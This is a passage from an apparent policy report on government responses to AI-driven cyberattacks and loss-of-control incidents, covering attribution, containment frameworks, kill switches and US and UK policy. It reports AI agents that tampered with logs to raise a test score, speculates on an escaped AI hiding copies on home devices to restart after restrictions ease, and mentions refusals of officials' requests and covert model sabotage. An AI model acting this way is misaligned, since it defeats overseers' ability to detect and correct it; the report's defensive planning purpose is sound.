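Four sessions are far too few to show how often real officials would choose any of these responses. Two-thirds of the players were analysts, and RAND made small changes to the scenario and the options between sessions. The findings come from observers' notes and do not include a count of how many players held each view. Rich Girven of RAND wrote in October 2025 that the organisation had run 52 sessions across nine AI scenarios, so these four are a small part of the programme.

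The finding that the responses conflict does not depend much on the number of players, because no government can easily treat China as an enemy and a partner in the same week. But the exercise left out the hardest part of attribution. The players received the correct answer after a week, so they never had to act on a probable answer or learn later that they were wrong. RAND may let players in future sessions attribute the attack quickly, which would help show whether better attribution changes their decisions.

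### A worked example with invented numbers

Leaders in a real crisis would have to weigh several explanations at once. Bayes' rule shows how new evidence should change the probability they give each one. They start with a probability for each explanation and multiply it by the chance of seeing the new evidence if that explanation were true. They then divide each result by the sum of all the results so that the new probabilities add up to 100 percent.

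Suppose an intelligence agency's network fails. Before anyone knows the details, officials put the probability that maintenance caused the failure at 90 percent, criminals at 5 percent, a state at 4.5 percent, and an uncontrolled AI at 0.5 percent (all invented numbers). Then a second network fails during a crisis with another country. Two failures so close together would be much more likely if a state were attacking than if maintenance were to blame.

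| Explanation | Probability before the second failure | Chance of a second failure if this is true | The two multiplied | Probability after the second failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 90% | 0.02 | 0.0180 | 52% |
| Criminals | 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 7% |
| A state | 4.5% | 0.3 | 0.0135 | 39% |
| An uncontrolled AI | 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 1% |

The second failure makes a state attack almost nine times as likely as before, but maintenance is still the most likely explanation. If the government retaliated now, there would be about a 61 percent chance that no state had attacked it. The risk of hitting the wrong country is even higher, because the remaining 39 percent is shared among all the states that might have attacked. If officials thought the rival in the crisis was twice as likely to be responsible as all other states combined, the probability that the rival did it would be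 26 percent.

How sure leaders should be before they retaliate depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If attacking an innocent country would do ten times as much harm as a justified retaliation would do good, they should wait until they are at least 91 percent sure. Attacking a nuclear power by mistake could do much more harm than that.

The results also depend heavily on how often networks fail together by accident, which nobody knows well. During a rush of urgent repairs like the one in November 2026, the chance of a second accidental failure might be 0.1 instead of 0.02, and the probability of a state attack would then be 13 percent. If the chance were only 0.005, the probability of a state attack would be 64 percent. Two careful officials could therefore draw very different conclusions from the same failures.

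Officials' initial suspicions also affect their conclusions. An official who initially gave a state attack a 9 percent chance and maintenance an 85.5 percent chance would end up at 57 percent for a state attack. One who started with a 5 percent chance of an uncontrolled AI, again lowering the chance of maintenance to compensate, would end up at 13 percent for an uncontrolled AI instead of 1 percent. Experts disagree so much about loss of control that there is no neutral starting figure.

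A little more evidence could settle the matter. Suppose engineers have a 60 percent chance of finding a faulty update on the second network if maintenance is to blame, but only a 5 percent chance otherwise. If they find one, the probability of a state attack drops from 39 to 6 percent. Leaders should therefore wait a day for the engineers if they can do so safely.

For simplicity, the example assumes that one explanation covers both failures. But the first failure could be an accident, and a state could take advantage of it by attacking the second network while people were busy repairing the first.

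### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998, the United States had to judge a series of intrusions into its military computers during a crisis with Iraq. Iraq was blocking United Nations weapons inspectors, and Washington was sending about 2,000 marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf. The investigation, codenamed Solar Sunrise, found at least 11 compromised systems, according to the National Security Archive (2023).

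The evidence seemed to point to Iraq. The intruders had come through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of Iraq's only links to the internet. The FBI's *SOLAR SUNRISE COMPUTER INTRUSION* (1998), a memo to its field offices, reported that the "scale and timing" of the intrusions had raised major concerns at the Defense Department. The systems were unclassified, but CIA Director George Tenet later testified that the intruders had reached logistics, administration and accounting systems, which the military needed in order to send forces abroad.

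Investigators traced the intruders through computers in several countries, including Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan, and sought nine court orders. The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security* reports that investigators quietly kept the intruders on systems they had already broken into and let them download worthless files while the trace continued. After three weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two 16-year-old boys in California. An older teenager in Israel, Ehud Tenenbaum, had been guiding them.

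The facts that pointed to Iraq were true but weaker evidence than they seemed. Hackers anywhere could route an attack through the Emirates. The attackers used a well-known flaw that military administrators had been told to fix two months earlier. The Pentagon also dealt with amateur hackers every day, which made them a likely explanation from the start.

Kozaryn (1998), in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, quotes Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre as saying that after about a week, "we became convinced that it was probably hackers." But the foreign connection kept officials from being sure. They could tolerate that doubt for another two weeks because the intruders had not disabled anything the military urgently needed. If the intrusions had shut down the logistics systems while troops were deploying to the Gulf, officials would have been under much more pressure to act on their first suspicion.

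Teenagers with AI agents could do the same today in much less time, and might be gone before investigators got a single court order. If they used a large company's model, though, investigators might find them faster through the company's logs than by following a trail through half a dozen countries.

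## How would a government stop an AI that was attacking its networks?

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on its own computers. A government would find it much harder to stop an AI attacking from thousands of other people's machines. No government is known to have faced this, so the plans come from theory, exercises and experience with ordinary malicious software. They follow the usual steps for a hacking incident: detect the attack, verify what it is, contain it, remove the intruder and recover. Governments can isolate a single network or data centre, but nobody has a reliable way to stop an AI that has spread around the world.

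### Detecting and verifying the attack

Someone first has to decide whether a strange event could be an attack. This person usually works for the company or agency that runs the network, or for the company that runs the AI, and the government may hear about the event much later. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack about a week after it peaked.

Such a delay could make the AI harder to stop. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short period after an escape when a capable AI still depends on computers that investigators can identify. Later it may have copies elsewhere. But if staff disconnect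 systems whenever something looks odd, they interrupt useful work and soon start ignoring alarms.

Specialists, usually at a national cyber agency, then have to find out whether an AI is involved, whether anyone is directing it, and whether it is still spreading. They would need information from the private owners of the affected networks. Waiting for certainty may let the AI spread further, but acting too soon may shut down healthy systems or lose a chance to trace the attacker. Investigators in the Solar Sunrise case left the intruders connected so that they could trace them.

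Officials need stronger evidence of an attack to shut down the power grid than to isolate one office's network. Gruetzemacher suggests that a government should use a containment measure only when the incident is doing roughly as much damage as the measure would. Officials also have to allow for the chance that the alarm is false. As a hypothetical example, suppose that isolating an office's network would cost $1 million and prevent $50 million of damage if the attack were real. Isolation would be worthwhile if the chance of a real attack were above 2 percent, so officials could act on a suspicion. If a power shutdown would cost $10 billion and prevent $12 billion of damage, the chance would have to be above 83 percent.

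### Deciding that it is a national crisis

A technician can disconnect a server, but declaring an emergency or calling in the armed forces generally requires ministers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes how senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France approached those decisions in three exercises that RAND Europe helped develop. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members.

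In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model that the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. Officials could pressure its developer only by admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product, and they had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. In the second turn, a competitor's model appeared that was just as capable, had few safeguards, and could be downloaded by anyone. The officials then lost most of their leverage because no company could withdraw the copies.

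In all three sessions, officials discussed when such attacks go from a routine problem to a national crisis. They had no agreed threshold, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Afterwards they wanted thresholds agreed in advance, independent experts who could assess AI models, and a review of how exposed important systems were.

Three exercises about criminals cannot show how a real cabinet would respond to an uncontrolled AI. But an uncontrolled AI would probably be even harder to recognise as a crisis, since it might make no demands. Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

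A threshold based on lost functions would be more useful than one based on the number of attacks, because that number can rise for months without any single day looking like an emergency, and most of the attacks may fail. For example, a government could agree to convene its cabinet whenever it lost one of its two kinds of missile-warning sensor, or could not reach a military command for half an hour. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese guidelines for companies that offer generative AI already define four levels of incident severity. Severity levels help in a crisis only if everyone knows who may do what at each level.

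Ministries would have to work together. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, describes a NATO exercise with simultaneous cyber, physical and information attacks in which the teams coordinated less well than a real crisis would require. Some teams joined remotely from their home countries and struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, has proposed a framework for containing an AI after a loss of control. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan will work, so governments have to prevent those cases. If regaining control is possible but extremely costly, the right response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

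An accidental loss of control results from the way systems interact. For example, many AI agents might react to one another faster than people can follow and use up a region's electricity. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for such cases. American stock exchanges halt trading when prices plunge, and nuclear reactors shut down when their readings become unsafe. Similarly, a circuit breaker could cut the connections between the agents, which should end the runaway process and give people time to investigate.

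In an adversarial loss of control, the AI deliberately undermines human control and adapts to whatever people do, so officials need more than a pause. They take increasingly drastic steps, each approved at a higher level than the last, and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

Gruetzemacher also sorts incidents into three classes by how much disruption they justify. The table gives an example of a measure for each.

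| Class | What the incident justifies | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to a single data centre | An automatic switch stops the AI | Operators isolate the affected system |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Regulators order an emergency shutdown of AI systems | Authorities divide or shut down networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Several countries shut down systems together | The government cuts off power, accepting catastrophic damage |

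An incident like the one at Hugging Face would call for Class 0 measures at most. Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve them for when humanity is about to lose control of its future, and would almost never let an automatic system trigger them.

The framework helps match the response to the danger, but it doesn't explain how officials would tell an accident from an adversary. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tampered with their logs, as an adversary might, but they were only trying to get a better test score. Gruetzemacher acknowledges both this gap and the vague boundaries between the classes.

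Automatic circuit breakers could also be dangerous in military networks. Gruetzemacher wants a broken circuit breaker to disconnect the system by default. Disconnecting an early warning system is unsafe, unlike closing a stock exchange, because the loss of its signal could look like the start of an attack. A better circuit breaker for such a system would switch to a separate backup, or block incoming commands while still letting sensor data out.

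An attacker who knew what triggered a circuit breaker could also set it off on purpose. Even without an attacker, circuit breakers can make things worse. China introduced one for its stock markets in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days, because investors had apparently rushed to sell before it could halt trading.

### Computers that belong to someone else

An AI needs data centres, networks and electricity to keep running, and in many countries private companies own most of this infrastructure. A cloud company can close a customer's account within minutes, but a government may need a court order or an emergency law to force it to do so. If the computers are abroad, the government has to ask for help or break into them.

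An AI that had spread to home computers would be harder to remove because the government would have to deal with thousands of owners who didn't know it was there. There is a precedent for removing malicious software without the owners' help. In December 2023, a court allowed the FBI to delete it from hundreds of American routers, mostly in homes and small offices, that a Chinese hacking group called Volt Typhoon had hijacked. But the order covered only routers in the United States, and an owner who restarted a router could undo the FBI's protection against reinfection.

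Foreign computers also limit what a national off switch could achieve. The British government rejected a proposal for one in September 2026, arguing that it would do little good if the same dangerous models remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That is a good reason not to rely on a national switch, but one might still be worth having because some of the computers in an attack could be in Britain.

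### When a state is giving the orders

If another state is running the AI, the government under attack can demand that it stop, threaten sanctions, or retaliate. The other state's leaders can then call the AI off. An AI that nobody controls has no economy or territory to threaten, so the government would want technical help from everyone, including its rivals.

Whether a response is sensible or disastrous can therefore depend on whether a rival government is behind the attack. If the victim tells a rival how the AI got in and which defences failed, the rival can protect its own networks against an uncontrolled AI, but a rival that is behind the attack learns what to try next. Similarly, if the victim breaks into a foreign data centre to stop the AI, it might be helping with a shared emergency or attacking another country's government.

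A state might also lose control of an AI that it had sent to attack someone. That state would know more than anyone else about how to stop the AI, but could help only by admitting to the attack. A state might also falsely claim to have lost control to avoid retaliation. The victim could test such a claim by asking for the AI's logs and any commands that would shut it down. Refusal would not prove that the state was lying, since it might be protecting other secrets, but useful help would make the claim more believable.

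Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover an AI that follows a state's orders, because somebody controls it. Until a government knows whether anyone controls the AI attacking it, the safest measures are reversible ones on its own territory, such as isolating its own networks. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game reached much the same conclusion.

### Measures of last resort

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone, at short notice, if an AI had spread around the world and threatened the government's survival. He examines three options and finds serious problems with all of them. He leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would probably be better in any smaller emergency.

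A government could release a "hunter/killer" AI that would spread through networks, find the hostile AI and delete it. It would have to be good at hacking and able to beat an opponent that adapts, while staying under human control. Vermeer doubts that it could do all of this, because the restrictions that kept it under control might also make it lose. It would have a big advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the hostile AI had to use whatever it could find. He also discusses "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves everywhere and use up the computing power that the hostile AI needs.

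Both ideas are speculative, though Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work than his other options, and the Zero Energy test has since made the hacking part more plausible. Both ideas would do the least physical damage, but they could crash the responder's own systems, especially old networks like NSANet. A rival that found an American hacking program copying itself through its military command network might well conclude that the United States was preparing to attack.

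A government could try to **shut down the global internet** in several ways. Networks constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and if the largest network companies all withdrew this information at the same time, most of the internet would become unreachable. Egypt's government cut off nearly the whole country this way for about five days in January 2011. But a worldwide shutdown would require controlling most of these companies at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States.

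Another way is to attack the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, operate its 13 root servers. If all the root servers stopped, most lookups would fail after about a day, when other computers' stored copies expired. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly, so the shutdown would probably harm people more than the AI.

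The third way is to disconnect the physical equipment. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most but not all traffic.

None of these methods would delete the AI, so people would still have to find and remove it without the internet. A shutdown would also disrupt banks, public safety and some military functions. Intelligence agencies would lose access to foreign websites, and perhaps to some classified links that share cables with ordinary traffic. Vermeer does not discuss how rivals would interpret a shutdown, but a government that saw the United States cutting undersea cables might reasonably think that a war was about to start.

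A government could try to disable the AI's computers with a **high-altitude electromagnetic pulse**, which a nuclear weapon produces when it explodes high above the ground. The pulse can damage electronics by creating high voltages in wires. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The AI's computers might still survive, because a windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and data centres may be well shielded. The electrical grid is more vulnerable, so the pulse could leave millions of people without power while the AI kept running on backup generators.

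Vermeer's plan could also cripple the government's own communications. When the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 77 kilometres above the Pacific in 1958, it disrupted long-distance radio across much of the ocean for hours. The plan would need explosions below 100 kilometres to produce the strongest electromagnetic pulse.

The greatest danger is how other nuclear powers would react. Vermeer writes that without a prior agreement, the operation would look "exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike". Those countries' early warning systems would detect missiles, and their leaders might then lose contact with their forces, which could set off a system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, which seems right, since it could start a nuclear war without stopping the AI.

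He suggests that a government might combine the options, using AI tools first and then shutting down the internet, because a hunter/killer AI could not easily travel through networks that were already down. More practically, he concludes that governments should plan with other countries in advance, which would let each one act on its own territory and make these desperate measures less necessary.

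### Removing the AI and recovering

Once the AI is contained, the owner of a single network can usually decide when to reconnect it, but ministers would probably have to approve ending a national shutdown. If they reconnect too early, the AI may return. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides copies of itself on home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts it when restrictions ease. This is speculative, and the AI would need access to a great many devices, but ordinary malware also returns when defenders miss a copy.

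Gruetzemacher warns that if digital networks stay down for days, supply chains could fail and the response could do more harm than the attack. He suggests restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" for checks before they return to normal use. Replacing the equipment would be safer but extremely expensive.

An intelligence agency would also have to decide which of its information to trust, because an AI that could read its databases might have changed them. The agency could restore copies from before the intrusion, but only if it knew when the intrusion began and had kept the copies offline. It would have to discard anything it had collected since then or check it against other sources. The government should restore early-warning systems first, with officers confirming each sensor's reports by voice until they trust the computers again.

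### Preparing to work without the network

Leaders are more likely to disconnect a network in time if they know the country can manage without it. Gruetzemacher therefore argues that preparing for a shutdown reduces the danger from AI, even though it doesn't make the AI systems themselves safer.

In May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, which asks American infrastructure operators to prepare to work without reliable telecommunications, internet access or outside suppliers (TechInformed, *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*). Operators should be able to continue in isolation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. They should also practise replacing systems or running them manually in case isolation fails. The American Hospital Association (2026) notes that disconnecting early could allow essential services to continue instead of shutting down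 completely. CISA had conflicts between countries in mind, but the same preparations would help against an uncontrolled AI.

Governments would also need a separate way to communicate. Smith and colleagues report that players in one Robot Insurgency session thought the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications they needed to organise a response. A backup is most useful if it shares no software with the main network. Because an AI can imitate a minister's voice, officials would need to confirm who they were talking to, for example with code words agreed in person.

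NORAD's staff couldn't do everything manually, but they could practise running a reduced service with a few important sensors and telephone reports. Rehearsals would also reveal dependencies, such as a backup telephone system that relies on the network it is supposed to replace. They would interrupt some surveillance, and a rival might misread the sudden drop in activity, so the government would be wise to announce larger rehearsals in advance.

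These preparations are worthwhile even if no AI ever escapes, because an agency that can work without its main network is also better prepared for a bad software update. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI accidents may become a normal part of life, and that countries able to absorb them with little loss could gain more from AI than those that developed it first.

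### The dangers of emergency shutdown powers

A government that can shut down computers in an emergency may be tempted to use that power for other purposes. Egypt's leaders cut off the internet in 2011 to weaken mass protests against them. In two Robot Insurgency sessions, players discussed building shutdown switches into many products and raised concerns about security and civil rights.

The rejected British proposal would have let a minister close data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. It would also have required data centres to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that, as safeguards, operators would have received as much notice as possible and could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court. Lord Tim Clement-Jones, who proposed similar powers in the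 House of Lords, said they would be a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. But notice and court hearings take time, which an AI might use to copy itself elsewhere.

A shutdown can also affect far more people than intended. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models because it feared that hackers would misuse them. Anthropic had no way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it cut off everyone, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. During an attack, an order like this could take AI tools away from the people defending the government's networks.

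The switch could fail, or an attacker could take control of it. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers that the software was meant to protect. A remote switch that could turn off every data centre in a country would be an obvious target for a hostile state or an AI. Switches that people have to operate on site are slower but much harder to hack.

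A reasonable compromise would let officials shut down a single facility immediately for perhaps a day, and require a court to approve anything longer. Ministers would have to approve a wider shutdown before it began, and the legislature would have to approve it soon afterwards. The government might lose valuable hours to these limits if an AI really were spreading, but false alarms and abuse would probably do more damage without them, since there are past cases of both and none of an AI escaping globally.

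## What have governments changed at home?

No American law clearly lets the government stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI model. In 2026 the Trump administration relied instead on a voluntary programme, an export-control law and a procurement law, and its use of both laws led to lawsuits. It also ordered federal agencies to improve their defences, but CISA, the agency that helps most of them do so, was short of staff and had no permanent head. Britain publishes more about its tests of AI models than America does, but it also has no special law for AI emergencies.

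### Early access to new models

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced how well its Mythos model could hack (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. An electricity company, for example, could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers had a similar one.

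Companies do not have to take part, and a clause in the order disclaims any licensing requirement. A president can give orders to federal agencies but needs a statute to make private companies get a licence. Just Security argues that the courts would have quickly stopped a mandatory system that had no statute behind it.

The Commerce Department already tested AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May, CAISI reached testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. But CAISI had no permanent legal standing, so a later administration could presumably close it.

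The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August without disclosing its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) and had still not published it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). This secrecy is the main objection to the framework itself, and a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the government to publish it. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) points out that the big companies have read the rules, while the government largely left open-source developers out of its preview.

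Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to hide what it can do. That reason does not apply to the procedure, and publishing who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can challenge it would not help an attacker.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the largely voluntary order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. This requirement led Anthropic to shut off both models for everyone.

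Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The government feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models for hacking. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and the government approved its use by some organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

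Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign spies had a factual basis but calls the legal theory novel. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given Commerce power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

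The action also changed other companies' behaviour. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government cleared a broad launch in July. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the programme is now voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion.

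Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a system, and OpenAI might have agreed to the delay anyway. But a company deciding whether to refuse a request would remember what happened to Anthropic. Because OpenAI complied, no court had to decide whether the government could have forced the delay.

The Center for American Progress accepts some restrictions and says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it worries about what a president could do with an unwritten power. For example, the government could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

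### Proposals in Congress

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, as long as the government discloses the decision and the company can challenge it in court. Congress might also be able to override the restriction. The think tank sees two bills introduced in 2026, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such a law. Other lawmakers have drafted legislation to give CAISI a permanent legal basis. A separate Senate bill covers how large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon report incidents.

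Testing and blocking would work best together. If the government found a serious danger in a model but could not block it, it might have to rely on the company's goodwill. Without a testing body, ministers deciding whether to block a model would have to act on tips from the company's rivals or customers, much as they apparently did in June. Neither power would reach a Chinese model that anyone can download.

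### Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon and Anthropic disputed whether a company that can influence an AI model endangers the armed forces that use it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. They later got a special version, Claude Gov, whose terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

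In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. When it refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

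The government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, told the court the Pentagon feared that if Anthropic disliked a military operation, it might "manipulate the software" so that the software did not work as the military expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. This would be a breach of integrity, and possibly a subtle one. A company could train a model to give slightly worse answers on certain subjects, and customers could not detect this by reading the model's billions of numbers. The government also pointed to occasions when Claude had refused officials' requests.

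Anthropic replied that it had no access to Claude Gov after delivery and could not see how the Pentagon used it. It could enforce its two limits only through a contract, and it had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The refusals the government often cited came from an ordinary commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

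The two courts disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under the first law. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its only remaining justification was distrust of a company that had publicly criticised it. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and the Pentagon had kept negotiating with it.

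On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC upheld the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the case depended partly on a list in that law, which covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that manipulation must also be malicious to count. The majority disagreed. It held that it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

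The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the President and the defence secretary must balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

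The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, but they also drew opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon acted. Although the government lost one case, the second designation remains in force, so Pentagon contractors may have to find out where they use Claude, report it, and stop using it on military work. In October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*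 that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

The Pentagon is right that a supplier's influence over its model is a security risk. If a model refuses a request from an officer in a warning centre during an attack, the officer is equally badly off whether or not the company meant harm. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) similarly argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. But every AI company trains its own models, so replacing Anthropic with a competitor leaves the same risk in place. A company that planned sabotage would also have no reason to announce its objections in advance. The Pentagon could reduce the risk more directly by testing each version on tasks the supplier has not seen, deciding for itself when to install updates, and keeping a second company's model ready.

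### Agencies' own defences

The least controversial part of the June order requires agencies to protect their own networks. These instructions are binding, unlike the arrangements for AI companies. Within 30 days, the Pentagon had to prioritise the defence of its systems, and the committee that sets rules for classified networks had to do the same for those networks. CISA had to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. However, the order sets no targets for the Pentagon and the committee and requires only "appropriate and expeditious action", so it is hard to show that either has failed to comply.

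The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Agencies must run it, but companies join voluntarily. It could keep several teams from unknowingly working on the same flaw and help administrators decide which patches are most urgent.

Agencies themselves are working on faster repairs. Roger Greenwell, whose agency runs the Pentagon's networks, said the intelligence community was working with industry on tools that could patch systems as new flaws appeared, according to ExecutiveGov. Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's technology chief, thought many failures had a more ordinary cause, such as employees changing systems without telling anyone. Automatic patching could make that problem worse unless someone checks what each patch will affect.

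The Air Force's cyber command is combining network segmentation with "zero trust", ExecutiveGov reports. Segmentation divides a network into separate sections, and zero trust means checking every user and device at every step, even inside the network. These measures help against both human and AI attackers, but they are slow to add to old networks, whose programs often rely on connecting freely to one another.

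AI-run defence is at an earlier stage. Mark Chatelain, technology chief of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, wants systems that can spot an intruder in network data and respond within microseconds. No human could approve a response that quickly, so somebody has to decide beforehand what the AI may do. Edacheril Mathew of the Defense Intelligence Agency wants clearly defined limits on AI agents because one agent's actions could affect every connected network. General Stanton's refusal to let agents change settings that their operators don't understand is one such limit.

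In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a policy for protecting its AI systems from threats such as tampering and malicious instructions hidden in data. The act also required security standards for companies that supply AI to the Pentagon. The fiscal 2025 act had already made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That provision is a statement of policy with no penalty attached, and it does not stop an AI from influencing what the president believes, which is the danger that worried General Shanahan.

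### CISA

The June order gives CISA more work, but the agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025 and has not had a Senate-confirmed director for nearly two years. An acting director can issue orders, but may find it harder to get money from Congress or persuade another agency to take an important system offline.

After officials linked the November breaches to China, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called on the administration to rebuild CISA. No one can know whether a larger agency would have prevented any of the breaches, but it would probably have found more of the neglected systems that ARTEX exploits, because finding them takes staff.

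CISA's directives bind civilian agencies such as the Treasury but do not cover classified networks such as NSANet, so even a fully staffed CISA could not have told the NSA how to install its patch.

### Britain's preparations

Britain has no law written for a loss of control over AI. In an emergency, ministers would probably use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations when existing powers are not enough. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. These safeguards are sensible, but ministers would have to decide what orders to give, and to whom, while the AI was spreading. The kill-switch proposal that the government rejected in September would have settled some of these questions in advance.

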